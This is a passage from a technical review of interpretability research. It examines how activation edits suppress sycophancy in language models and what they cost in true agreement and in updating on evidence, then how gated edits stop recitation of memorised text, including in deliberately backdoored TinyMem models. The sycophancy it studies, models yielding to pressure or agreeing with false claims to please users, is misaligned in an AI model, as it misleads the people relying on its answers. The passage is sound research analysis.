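Buchan takes the unequal drops as evidence against a uniform push towards "no", but such a push could produce similar drops, because agreement rates near 100% are a poor guide to how firmly a model agrees. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" are 3 for a claim about tea and 8 for a claim about the Earth. The model then answers "yes" 95% of the time to the first and 99.97% to the second, rates that are hard to tell apart in 20 trials. If an edit subtracts 5 from both log-odds, agreement falls to 12% on tea but only to 95% on the Earth. Buchan allows for something like this when he notes that agreeing with both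 sides may be a sign of shallow agreement. Measuring the log-odds before and after the edit would test whether the push is uniform.

Buchan could predict the size of the edit's effect on a topic from the lower of the topic's two agreement rates, which is 95% for cats and dogs and 16% for books and films. This lower rate had a correlation of 0.88 with the effect across the 25 topics, and 0.84 across 12 new ones. Part of the correlation may be built in, since the model has less agreement to lose on a topic where it already rejects one side. Zoos were a clear exception among the new topics. The model agreed 73% of the time that they are unethical and 87% of the time that they are ethical, which predicted a drop of 72%, but the actual drop was 24%.

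The choice of prompt turned out to matter a great deal. Buchan repeated the test at half the strength on three sycophantic topics and three true statements, using the same vector with three prompts:

| Prompt | Sycophantic agreement | Agreement with true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Friend in casual conversation | 93% → 41% | 100% → 97% |
| Neutral, with no role | 5% → 0% | 100% → 70% |
| Expert giving an honest assessment | 2% → 2% | 100% → 93% |

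The edit did the most harm with the neutral prompt, where there was hardly any sycophancy to remove. The samples are small (the 70% comes from about 30 answers), but the pattern is worrying for anyone who wants to leave an edit switched on. The edit would then run on ordinary factual questions as well as friendly chat, although Buchan computed the vector only from friendly chat.

A random direction produced a gap of only 7.3 points between the two kinds of agreement, compared with 74.6 for the real direction, so the pattern isn't just an effect of disturbing the model. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, however, the method lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful comparison. The result rests on one small model and one way of finding the direction.

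### Separate representations and a direction that reaches both

Buchan also tested whether the two kinds of agreement look different inside the model. He collected activations at layer 8 from runs in which the model agreed on a sycophantic topic and from runs in which it agreed with a true statement. For each group, he found the ten directions along which the activations varied most, which together span a subspace. He then compared the two subspaces using the angles $\theta_i$ between them:

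$$\text{similarity} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\cos^2\theta_i$$

The similarity between the subspaces was 0.153, on a scale where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. When Buchan pooled the activations and split them at random into groups of the same sizes, the average similarity was 0.317, so the real groups were much less alike than expected by chance.

He then measured how much of the steering direction lay in each subspace. If $U$ is a matrix whose columns are the ten directions, and $\hat v$ is the steering direction scaled to length 1, the share is $\|U^{\top}\hat v\|^2$. It was 0.314 for sycophantic agreement and 0.334 for factual agreement. The shares can be this similar even if the subspaces are different. For example, if one kind of agreement varied along $(1,0)$ and the other along $(0,1)$, they would be completely separate, but the vector $(1,1)$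 would have an equal component along each, so adding it would disturb both. Buchan concludes that the distinction is readable from the activations but not "writable" with this vector.

The first half of that summary needs some caution. The sycophantic group was mostly about pets, drinks and seasons, while the factual group was about vaccines, evolution and the moon, so the subspaces could differ because the subjects do. Random splits don't test for this because they mix the subjects together. Buchan also recorded the activations before the model began to answer, so repeated trials of one statement should have given nearly the same activation each time. If so, the 54 activations in the factual group amount to about six distinct data points, one per prompt, which is very little data for estimating ten directions.

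The second half is safer because the model's behaviour also supports it. Buchan offers two explanations for why the edit nonetheless affected the groups so differently. Individual attention heads might separate the two kinds of agreement, and the distinction might be diluted when their outputs are added to the residual stream. If so, editing the right heads should reduce one kind without reducing the other. Alternatively, the difference might develop while the model generates its answer, because a small early change affects some content more than other content. In that case, editing heads at a single layer would be no more specific than his own edit.

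### Accepting a valid correction

A useful model has to agree with true statements and change its answer when a user gives it a good reason. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, pushback without evidence corrected only 13–14% of wrong answers and overturned a much larger share of right ones. An edit that made those models ignore such pushback would therefore lose few corrections, but one that made them ignore evidence would be much worse.

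Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the two responses separately in a paper from August 2026. The model answers a question, receives a second message and answers again. If its first answer was right, the user names a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. If its first answer was wrong, the second message contains a passage that supports the right one. In one version of the test the passage comes as a reference note, and in another the user presents it as their own view. This gives two rates:

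$$R_{\text{yield}} = \frac{\text{right answers that become wrong under pressure}}{\text{all right first answers}}$$

$$R_{\text{update}} = \frac{\text{wrong answers that become right after evidence}}{\text{all wrong first answers}}$$

A good model rarely yields to pressure but often updates after a reference note. The researchers tested four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on misconceptions, obscure facts, true-or-false claims and maths problems. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B yielded to pressure 70.5% of the time on average and updated after a reference note 60.7% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 17.1% and 53.7%. All four models updated less often when the user presented the same passage as a personal view. In Gemma-3-4B, the update rate fell from 59.8% to 44.7%, so even unedited models can update too rarely when the user is right.

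The largest losses followed further training, and activation editing produced much smaller ones. Ma and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two replies to the other. In this case the preferred reply kept a correct answer under pressure. These are the changes in Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points:

| Questions | Yielding to pressure | Updating after a note | Updating after the user's evidence |
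|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| True-or-false claims (EX-FEVER) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Maths problems (AQuA) | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |

On true-or-false claims, the unedited model had accepted about 80% of valid corrections from a note, so the training removed most of that ability. On obscure facts, the same kind of training made the model both less likely to yield to pressure and more responsive to evidence. Across the four models, training against pressure reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and question set, but in nine of those 12 the model got worse at some form of updating its answers.

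The loss can be avoided. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on both goals together, yielding on the true-or-false claims still fell by 26.4 points, and updating improved slightly. Joint training worked less well elsewhere, and in seven of the 16 combinations one goal improved at the expense of the other.

Ma and colleagues tested steering only on TruthfulQA, where its effects were small. Twelve settings were meant only to reduce yielding and did not include the correction described below. Eight of them reduced it, by 2 to 11 points. In three of those eight, at least one form of updating got worse, by at most 5.3 points. The test set contained 120 questions, and a loss of 5.3 points means four questions. Updating after a reference note improved in six of the eight. This is weak evidence that steering has the same trade-off as training, but it doesn't prove that steering is safe either.

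To explain the trade-off, the researchers compared the average shift in a model's activations caused by the pressure message with the average shift caused by the evidence. The cosine between these two directions was positive for all four models on all four sets of questions, ranging from 0.40 to 0.84. The researchers also ranked MLP neurons and attention heads by their estimated contribution to yielding to pressure and to updating on evidence. On TruthfulQA, the two top-50 lists of neurons shared 32 to 45 members, depending on the model.

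Some of this overlap probably arises because both directions compare a conversation that has a second message with one that has none, so both include the effect of receiving another message. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction"* reports cosines of 0.64 to 0.88 between its directions for the presence of different kinds of pushback, and attributes much of that similarity to the length and format of the prompt. The shared neurons may also include many that help choose an answer whatever the reason for choosing it. A control with a neutral second message, such as "thanks, please answer again", would show how much overlap remains.

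The remedy in the paper is to remove the shared part before steering. If $v_y$ is the direction for yielding and $v_u$ the direction for updating, the new direction is

$$v_y^{\perp} = v_y - \frac{v_y \cdot v_u}{\|v_u\|^2}\,v_u$$

This is the same projection that was used to remove gender from word vectors, applied here to the steering vector. Moving along $v_y^{\perp}$ leaves an activation's component along $v_u$ unchanged. When the cosine between $v_y$ and $v_u$ is 0.6, which is typical of these models, the new vector keeps 80% of the old one's length, which is ample for steering. The researchers corrected the updating direction in the same way.

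Ma and colleagues tried 36 settings with and without this correction, covering four models, three places to edit and three goals. They counted a setting as selective if yielding didn't rise and both forms of updating improved. The correction raised the number of selective settings from five to ten, but three of the ten didn't reduce yielding at all, and in Qwen3-8B the only selective setting gained only one question on each form of updating. The best result for Gemma-3-4B came from editing attention heads without the correction, which reduced yielding by 10.3 points and raised the two forms of updating by 6.2 and 9.9 points. Ma and colleagues call the exercise preliminary, which seems right.

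### The parts of sycophancy

Removing a shared component makes sense only if the remainder still affects the behaviour. Vennemeyer and colleagues provide the best evidence that it does, in their 2025 paper on whether sycophancy is one thing. They computed separate mean-difference directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. Both kinds of agreement involved the same sort of question and differed only in whether the user's claim was true, so the comparison wasn't confounded by subject matter, as Buchan's was.

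In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. They began to diverge at about layer 10, and by layer 25 their cosine was 0.07. The praise direction was nearly at right angles to both in every layer. Four other models showed the same pattern. In the early layers of Llama 3.3 70B, the directions classified nearly all of 20,000 disagreements correctly, but they mislabelled 4,213 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements as genuine, compared with 749 in the late layers.

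This suggests a reason for Buchan's result. At layer 8, his model may not yet have represented the difference between agreeing with a mistake and agreeing with a fact, at least not in a form that a mean difference could detect. Editing at a later layer isn't an easy fix, because Buchan found that an edit at layer 16 also damaged agreement with facts, and one at layer 24 had almost no effect.

Detecting two directions doesn't prove that a model uses them separately, so Vennemeyer and colleagues steered along each one and measured all three behaviours. The first column of numbers is the average change in the behaviour they targeted, and the second is the average of the largest change in either of the others:

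| Model and direction | Targeted behaviour | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, sycophantic agreement | 16.6 points | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, genuine agreement | 8.7 points | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophantic agreement | 7.1 points | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, genuine agreement | 7.6 points | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, praise | 38.8 points | 7.9 |

The separation is impressive, but the researchers steered the model to agree with false claims *more* often, which is the opposite of what a remedy should do. They had kept only questions the model could answer reliably, so it almost never agreed with a false claim to begin with. Their sycophantic direction may also partly represent falsehood, because they read the activations at the end of the reply, after the model had written either a true sum or a false one.

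They did test suppression on a harder set of 2,451 prompts based on TruthfulQA. The unedited Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies and with true claims in 6.2%. Subtracting the sycophantic direction lowered these figures to 45.3% and 6.0%. The edit was very selective in absolute terms, but in relative terms it removed 9% of the false agreement and 3% of the true agreement, a ratio of about three to one. The ratio for Buchan's cruder vector was more than four to one, even with all six facts included. The three-to-one ratio is very uncertain because the drop in true agreement amounts to only about five replies. Still, subtracting a direction for sycophantic agreement has not yet reduced it much on realistic questions.

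Sycophantic agreement may itself have parts. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* compares giving way on a fact with giving way on an opinion. In the factual examples, the model corrects a false claim and then validates it after the user insists. In the opinion examples, it first disagrees or stays neutral and then adopts the user's view. The researchers trained a probe on one form and tested it on the other, then did the same with steering vectors. Here are the results for the same form, followed by the results when the probe or vector came from the other form:

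| Test | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting factual sycophancy (AUROC) | 0.98, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.70 |
| Detecting opinion sycophancy (AUROC) | 0.93, 0.91 | 0.92, 0.61 |
| Range of factual sycophancy under steering | 68, 64 points | 22, 11 points |
| Range of opinion sycophancy under steering | 80, 82 points | 59, 19 points |
| Cosine between the two vectors | +0.84 | −0.11 |

In Gemma, deference to opinions and deference on facts look like a single behaviour, and a vector from either works on both. In Llama they are largely separate, and a vector from one loses half or more of its effect when applied to the other. An edit that works against deference to opinions in Llama may therefore do little about deference on facts.

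Using two separate vectors can reduce sycophancy further than using one combined vector. With the combined vector, the lowest rates the researchers could reach in Llama while keeping unclassifiable replies below their limit were 11% for factual sycophancy and 14% for opinion sycophancy. With two vectors whose strengths they chose separately, the lowest rates were 9% and 7%. Some of that gain may come from trying more settings, since two strengths allow many more combinations.

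The probe results are also weaker evidence than their scores suggest, because phrases such as "you're absolutely right" could account for much of what the probes detected. A classifier that used only the words of the reply scored 0.97 and 0.91 on Gemma's two forms and 0.88 and 0.84 on Llama's, not far below the probes. More importantly, every user in the factual examples was wrong, so a vector that stopped the model from ever changing its answer would have scored perfectly.

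Two papers offer explanations for why one crude vector can reduce sycophancy even if sycophancy has several parts. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) proposes that the different modes of sycophancy share a dominant axis, which a single vector captures, while the features that distinguish them lie in dimensions that the vector misses. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that a mean difference over mixed examples still overlaps with each behaviour in the mixture. On either account, a single vector can reduce several forms of sycophancy together, but it also reduces genuine agreement if that shares the same axis.

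### What a fair test would measure

Activation editing has a reasonable defence. In the main dual-stance test, the loss of true agreement was a fraction of the reduction in sycophancy, and a user who wants a less obliging companion might accept that loss. Buchan tested a simple vector at one layer and acknowledges that better-aimed methods might pass. The most promising candidates, Hassani and colleagues' conditional subtraction and Genadi and colleagues' attention-head edit, haven't had the full test. Genadi and colleagues did count useful corrections, but only when the user expressed doubt without giving evidence.

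Whether a given amount of damage is acceptable depends on how often users are right. Let $F$ be the fall in agreement with false claims, $T$ the fall in agreement with true ones, and $q$ the share of users' claims that are true. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the edit improves the model's answers overall when

$$(1-q)\,F > q\,T, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q < \frac{F}{F+T}$$

With $F = 40$ points and $T = 10$ points, the edit helps as long as fewer than 80% of claims are true. People are often right about everyday facts, so the share of true claims could exceed that. On Buchan's settled facts, $F$ was about zero because the model already rejected the false versions, so the edit could only make things worse.

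A fair evaluation therefore needs two measurements of the same model with the same edit at the same strength. The first is how often the model gives in when the user is wrong or offers only pressure. The second is how often it agrees when the user is right, or changes its answer when the user supplies good evidence. The edit succeeds if the first rate falls and the second doesn't. For matters of taste, where nobody is right, the researcher can present both sides and count how often the model agrees with each. The test should include neutral prompts as well as prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, because Buchan's edit did its worst damage on neutral prompts.

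## Can an edit stop a model reciting memorised text?

Edits can stop most word-for-word recitation, but they usually make the model's other output clearly worse. In Pythia-6.9B, a gated edit cut the share of test passages that the model recited from 89.3% to 7.0%, while perplexity on other text rose from 19.5 to 29.2. In a newer model, the same method stopped the model from reciting some documents only by making its predictions much worse, and it mostly failed on records that appeared eight times in the training data. Very little of the evidence concerns copyrighted books.

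### Where recitation happens

Editing would be easy if one small part of the model stored memorised text. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, looked for such a part in GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model. They gave it the first 50 tokens of 13,450 passages from its training data. It reproduced the next 50 tokens perfectly for 442 passages, which they compared with 12,422 passages where it got at most the first ten of those tokens right.

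The first experiment replaced the tokens of each prompt one at a time with random ones. In a newsletter sign-up notice, replacing the single word "email" shortened the correct continuation by 45 tokens, even though the word came about 20 tokens before the continuation began. The model usually continued with sensible text that wasn't the memorised passage. This is encouraging for editing because a small change can be enough to stop a model reciting. On average, though, such changes disrupted memorised passages less than other passages.

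Stoehr and colleagues then computed the gradient of each weight, which measures how much the prediction error would change if the weight changed slightly. For memorised passages, the gradients were smaller overall but more concentrated in the lower layers. One attention head in layer 1 stood out. Its attention to a token had a correlation of −0.97 with the token's frequency in the training data, so it attended mostly to rare words such as "Washington" and "Subscribe". Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a passage's rare words to identify it and look up the rest.

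That doesn't mean the head stores memorised text, or that a researcher could remove the text by switching the head off. Other components looked important when Stoehr and colleagues swapped activations between prompts instead of computing gradients. Even when they retrained only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, they found it hard to remove memorised passages without changing the model's other continuations.

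Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), the Stanford researchers who traced the Harry Potter sentence token by token, give a reason for this difficulty in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They started two training runs from the same partly trained Pythia model, using the same data except that one run also included some new passages. This produced one model that had memorised the passages and a nearly identical control that had never seen them.

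Even without having memorised the passages, the control model correctly predicted about 25% of the memorised tokens. To study the rest, Huang and colleagues copied activations into it from the model that had memorised a passage. Copying the last layer's activation made the control model produce the next memorised token 85% of the time. But no single copied activation made it produce four memorised tokens in a row, so the information about a passage is spread over many tokens.

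They also tested how much recitation depends on the weights that had changed. For one layer at a time, they copied only the input to an MLP or attention block into the control model and let its own weights compute the output. In most layers, this worked more than half as well as copying the output. The control model had learned those weights from general text alone, so recitation must rely heavily on general language processing. For a few blocks in the lower layers, copying the input worked only about 30% as well, which fits Stoehr and colleagues' finding that lower layers matter most.

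The head that attends to rare words may be part of this general machinery, because, as Huang and colleagues point out, other researchers have found attention to rare tokens in transformers that had never seen the passage. Better models also memorise more easily. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters could recite longer stretches after seeing a passage 20 times than one with 160 million parameters could after 40.

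Most of these experiments used very small models, but they imply that an edit has to act repeatedly while the model writes, because no activation in the prompt contains the whole passage and one edit there can't delete it. They also imply that the edit will interfere with computations the model needs for ordinary text. Stoehr and colleagues had suggested limiting this interference by training a classifier on the activations to detect recitation as it begins, then diverting the model.

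### Random features and the openings of 40 books

The simplest attempt used no such detector. Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, asked Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google chat model from 2024, for the first few lines of 40 well-known books. In each of 100 runs, they randomly chose a layer (9, 20 or 31), one of that layer's 131,072 sparse autoencoder features, and a strength $\beta$ between −100 and 100. They then steered along the feature's direction by $\beta$ times the highest activity observed for that feature.

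Each reply's score was the length of the longest sequence it shared with the true opening, allowing gaps, divided by the length of the opening. This catches near-copies that an exact-match test would miss. If the units are words, for example, "Call me old Ishmael" scores 1 against *Moby Dick*'s "Call me Ishmael".

Recall fell clearly only when the strength was above 50 in either direction. It fell at all three layers, and Suri and colleagues could not find a particular feature responsible. They conclude that any strong enough disturbance reduces recitation, and they take this as support for the method.

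This result is better seen as a warning, because random directions normally serve as a control, and an effect that almost any of them can produce isn't specific to recitation. Asked for the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the strongly steered model wrote about the phrase "meow" when given a feature for cats, described a chilly morning in San Francisco when given a feature for that city, and produced a jumble of words about pain and terrible things when given a feature for distress. These replies avoid copying the book but are not useful answers.

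In their abstract, Suri and colleagues describe the cost as "minimal degradation in model performance". Their own measurements of language quality are much less reassuring. METEOR scores a paraphrase by its similarity to one written by a person, and higher is better. The perplexity ratio compares replies from the edited model with replies from the unedited one:

| Layer edited | METEOR | Perplexity ratio |
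|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6 | 1.0 |
| 31 | 21.9 | 1.79 |
| 20 | 17.6 | 1.80 |
| 9 | 13.9 | 2.17 |

Even at the best layer, paraphrasing scores fell by a third. On average, perplexity was 1.9 times the unedited level. The averages probably understate the damage from edits strong enough to stop recitation, because they include weaker edits. Strengths were drawn evenly between −100 and 100, so about half the runs would have had strengths between −50 and 50, where recall hardly changed.

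The claim of minimal degradation fits only the test scores for edits at layer 31, which stayed close to the unedited level on five tests of reasoning and general knowledge, even at high strengths. Edits at layer 9 did much more damage. A model can evidently still choose the right option in a test while writing noticeably worse prose.

The perplexity ratio of 1.9 isn't comparable with the perplexity figures for Pythia. Suri and colleagues used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to score text written by Gemma, so the ratio reflects how well GPT-2 predicts that text, whereas the Pythia figures measure how well the edited model itself predicts existing text.

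### From a likelihood ratio to an edit

Gated Subspace Steering, the method developed by Zhang and colleagues, tries to intervene only where a model is reciting. It starts by comparing the model with a reference model that has seen the passage less. If $p$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the two models' probabilities, the signal for token $x_t$ is

$$\omega_t = \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

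Suppose the model gives the next token a probability of 0.9. If the reference model gives it 0.85, the signal is $\log(0.9/0.85) \approx 0.06$, and the token was probably easy to predict from general knowledge. If the reference model gives it only 0.1, the signal is $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$, and the model has probably memorised something.

A positive signal can also mean that the model is better than the reference at the subject or the language. Across Zhang and colleagues' twelve settings, between 47% and 94% of tokens had a positive signal, too many to treat them all as memorised. But the signal does provide information that the model's confidence alone does not. In a test on predictable text the model had never seen, a detector based on confidence alone gave false alarms 16.5% of the time, while one based on $\omega$ gave none. Both were set to catch 90% of the true cases.

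The choice of reference model matters too. Three references that had not seen the test passages separated memorised from new passages perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. A copy of the original model with added noise scored 0.58, barely better than chance. A suitable reference is easy to get for Pythia because its developers published copies saved throughout training. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the copy from step 2,000 of 143,000.

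The reference model is needed only for calibration. While the edited model runs, a probe has to recognise likely recitation from the activation alone. Let $u$ be the probe's direction and $v$ the direction of the edit. Ignoring the gate for now, the edit is

$$h' = h - (u\cdot h)\,v$$

The aim is to choose $u$ and $v$ so that this lowers the probability of memorised tokens as much as possible. For each high-signal token, Zhang and colleagues compute the gradient $g$ of its log-probability with respect to the activation $h$. This vector points in the direction that would raise the probability fastest. For a small edit, the log-probability falls by about $(u\cdot h)(g\cdot v)$. Averaged over the high-signal tokens, the fall is

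$$u^{\top}Mv, \qquad\text{where}\qquad M = \text{average of } h g^{\top}$$

Making $u$ longer would increase this value without limit, so they fix the average squared size of the probe's reading on low-signal tokens, which stand in for ordinary text. With $\Sigma$ as the average of $hh^{\top}$ over those tokens, the problem is

$$\max_{u,v}\; u^{\top}Mv \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad u^{\top}\Sigma u = 1,\quad \|v\| = 1$$

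An example with two numbers per activation shows what the limit does. Suppose

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 3\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Reading the second number and editing the first is the better choice, with a benefit of 2. Reading the first and editing the second corresponds to the largest entry of $M$, which is 3, but the first number is also typically large on ordinary tokens, with an average square of 4. A probe that reads it therefore has to be half as sensitive, which reduces the benefit from 3 to 1.5. This example also shows why it can make sense to detect recitation along one direction and edit along another.

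The general solution is similar. Zhang and colleagues write $\Sigma$ as $LL^{\top}$ and define $\tilde{u} = L^{\top}u$, so the limit on $u$ becomes the condition that $\tilde{u}$ has length 1. The best $\tilde{u}$ and $v$ are then the leading left and right singular vectors of $L^{-1}M$, which standard software can compute (a small multiple of the identity is added to $\Sigma$ first, for numerical stability). This closed-form solution needs no iterative training, although computing $M$ still requires gradients from the model.

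Finally, a gate applies the edit, multiplied by a strength $\beta$, only where $|u\cdot h|$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. The threshold is usually set so that the gate fires on 10% of tokens in a calibration text, but the rate can differ on other kinds of text. A gate calibrated to 10% on general web text fired on 3.8% of tokens in answers full of numbers and on 12.7% in chat instructions.

The closed-form solution applies to less of the evidence than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues used it for the main tests on very small models, but their results for Pythia and Qwen come from a simpler recipe. They compute $M$ separately for high-signal and low-signal tokens, subtract one from the other, and take the leading singular vectors without the rescaling by $L$. The edit is also different:

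$$h' = h - \beta\,\frac{\max(0,\;u\cdot h - \epsilon)}{u\cdot v}\,v$$

(If $u\cdot v$ is below 0.001, they use 0.001 instead.) With $\beta = 1$, this normally lowers the probe's reading exactly to the threshold. Many of the tests use $\beta = 10$, which turns a reading of 1 above the threshold into one of 9 below it. The proof that the directions are optimal doesn't cover this recipe. Even for the original recipe, it covers only the estimated effect of a small, ungated edit.

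### Pythia and the TinyMem models

For the main Pythia tests, Zhang and colleagues used 1,632 passages from the Pile, the collection of text on which Pythia was trained. The model saw 32 tokens and had to produce the next 40 exactly. They compared the gated edit with several other methods, including Slimming, which switches off selected neurons, and Durable, which changes weights:

| Method | Pythia-2.8B recited | Pythia-2.8B perplexity | Pythia-6.9B recited | Pythia-6.9B perplexity |
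|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 21.8 | 89.3% | 19.5 |
| Gated edit | 6.9% | 28.3 | 7.0% | 29.2 |
| Slimming | 14.5% | 23.4 | 33.5% | 18.9 |
| Durable | 6.9% | 35.5 | 14.7% | 23.3 |

The best method depends on how much recitation is tolerable. On the smaller model, the gated edit is the better choice for keeping recitation below 10%, since Durable achieved the same rate with much higher perplexity. On the larger model, the gated edit left the least recitation but raised perplexity by 50%. Durable left about twice as much recitation but raised perplexity by only 20%, and Slimming removed well over half of the recitation without raising perplexity.

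The gated edit took 0.21 seconds on Pythia-6.9B, while Slimming took 280 seconds. The gated edit's time excludes the one-off work of finding the directions, so its actual advantage is smaller.

The results look better on TinyMem, a set of small models that researchers train to memorise on purpose. Some do arithmetic and others write English. In the "noise" versions they memorise corrupted examples, and in the "backdoor" versions a trigger sets off a memorised continuation. LEACE serves as one of the baselines. Each cell gives the share of memorised text recited, followed by accuracy for the arithmetic models and perplexity for the English ones:

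| Model | No edit | LEACE | Gated edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, noise | 34.6%, 97.0% | 0%, 74.1% | 0%, 97.0% |
| Arithmetic, backdoor | 99.4%, 96.8% | 0%, 77.8% | 0%, 96.8% |
| English, noise | 17.6%, 57.7 | 13.2%, 65.6 | 0%, 63.1 |
| English, backdoor | 100%, 58.5 | 100%, 65.1 | 0%, 63.2 |

LEACE stopped recitation in the arithmetic models but lowered their accuracy by about 20 points. In the English models, it left most or all of the recitation in place. LEACE guarantees that linear classifiers can't detect the erased property, but apparently a model can still recite after that. The gated edit stopped all the recitation in every version, but it wasn't always the best method. On the English model with noise, four methods that switch off neurons also reached 0% recitation, with a perplexity of about 57.

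To test whether the signal $\omega$ was responsible for the edit's effect, Zhang and colleagues recomputed the directions from randomly chosen tokens and from low-signal tokens. The arithmetic model with noise recited 18.4% of the memorised text with random tokens and 34.8% with low-signal ones, compared with 34.6% without an edit, so the signal clearly mattered there. In the backdoor version, random tokens were enough to reduce recitation from 99.4% to 21.4%, so much of the edit's success there doesn't depend on finding the right tokens.

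The gate contributes less than the method's name suggests. Without it, the edit still stopped all recitation in the English models with noise, though perplexity was 2.4 to 4.1 points higher. But a better gate would help a lot. In a test on Pythia-2.8B, the ordinary gate left 8.5% of passages recited and raised perplexity from about 22.4 to 24.7. When the researchers allowed the edit only at tokens known to be recited, 9.7% of passages were still recited and perplexity stayed at 22.4. Ordinary text contains few such tokens, so the restricted edit was bound to have little effect on perplexity, but it also stopped nearly as much recitation. Most of the rise in perplexity in that test therefore came from the gate allowing edits at tokens that were not recited.

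### Documents and personal records in Qwen

Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024, on documents they wanted it to memorise. They used 150 documents from each of three fields, with eight copies of each document and six passes through the data. The model then recited over 90% of them, continuing a 50-token prompt correctly for another 50 tokens. These are the results of a strong edit, with $\beta = 10$:

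| Documents | Recited | Perplexity on control documents |
|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 91.3% → 2.7% | 1.09 → 20.9 |
| Financial news | 93.3% → 5.4% | 1.10 → 22.5 |
| Machine-learning abstracts | 91.9% → 9.4% | 1.46 → 3.0 |

In the first two fields, the edit nearly ended recitation but made the model about 20 times worse at predicting the control documents. This comparison is flawed because the control documents also helped to determine the directions, and a perplexity of 1.09 is suspiciously low for medical text that a model hasn't seen before. If the model had largely memorised the controls too, part of the rise in perplexity would come from the edit suppressing memorised text, as intended. A weaker edit with a higher threshold did less damage. On the medical abstracts, it reduced recitation to 23.3% and raised perplexity to 2.0.

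The tests on personal records give a clearer measure of the damage, because they include an unrelated task. The researchers invented 100 records, each with a name, an email address, a phone number and an account number. They mixed one, three or eight copies of each record into a training set of school maths problems. A record counted as recovered if the model produced all three contact and account details. Here are the results for the same strong edit:

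| Copies of each record | Records recovered | Accuracy on maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% → 0% | 59.7% → 34.0% |
| 3 | 77% → 1% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| 8 | 100% → 84% | 60.0% → 47.3% |

With three copies of each record, the edit protected nearly every record but removed most of the model's ability to solve the problems. With eight copies, it protected only 16 records in full, and the model still gave the correct email address for all 100. With a single copy, there was nothing to suppress, but the edit still lowered accuracy by 26 points. A weaker edit ($\beta = 3$) kept accuracy at 55.0% with three copies but left 59% of the records recoverable.

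Repetition alone can't explain why the edit failed on records with eight copies, because it stopped the model reciting most of the documents, which also had eight copies. A record's details may be harder to suppress because an email address has no natural alternative wording, whereas a sentence in a medical abstract has many. After seeing a record 48 times, a model may also assign its text such a high probability that even a strong edit doesn't change the most likely token. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

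Researchers can easily miss this sort of damage if they judge only how well the text reads. In another test on the maths problems, an edit with $\beta = 3$ lowered accuracy from 59.3% to 54.3%, but it raised the quality score that a Llama model gave the answers by 0.12 on a ten-point scale.

### Waiting for two tokens in a row

One way to reduce false alarms is to edit only when the probe's reading passes the threshold on two consecutive tokens. Zhang and colleagues compared this two-token gate with the ordinary one, using the same directions, threshold and strength in each test:

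| Test | No edit | One-token gate | Two-token gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, passages recited | 66.5% | 14.2% | 17.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B, perplexity | 22.4 | 24.9 | 24.0 |
| Qwen, maths answers recited | 99.7% | 53.8% | 84.8% |
| Qwen, accuracy on new maths problems | 98.2% | 77.7% | 94.0% |
| Qwen, medical abstracts recited | 91.3% | 2.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen, perplexity on control documents | 1.09 | 20.9 | 1.77 |
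| Qwen, records with three copies recovered | 77% | 1% | 35% |
| Qwen, accuracy with three copies | 61.0% | 22.0% | 46.7% |

(The 98.2% is so high because that test used only problems that the model had already solved.)

The two-token gate works well on Pythia, where it keeps 94% of the reduction in recitation and removes about a third of the added perplexity. It also fired in fewer ordinary passages, 49.7% instead of 78.4%. Raising the threshold of the one-token gate would also make it fire less often, so Zhang and colleagues compared the two gates at equal firing rates. Waiting for a second token still had a small advantage. The two-token gate reduced recitation by 49.0 points and the stricter one-token gate by 45.4, while both spoiled the same share of correct predictions.

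On Qwen, the two-token gate mostly avoids damage by letting the model recite. It keeps only a third of the reduction on maths answers and has no effect on records with eight copies, all of which remain recoverable. A likely reason is that signs of memorisation often appear on isolated tokens. When the researchers measured $\omega$ in a smaller Qwen model trained on the same maths problems, runs of positive signal lasted 1.64 tokens on average, and 60.8% lasted only one token. If the probe's readings are similarly scattered, a gate that waits for a second token will miss most runs.

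### Near-copies and the missing tests on books

An edit can pass a test for exact recitation by changing very little. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the model had memorised a notice about a web forum that had moved. The edited model reproduced the start of the notice word for word, left out "(if necessary)", and then wrote something different.

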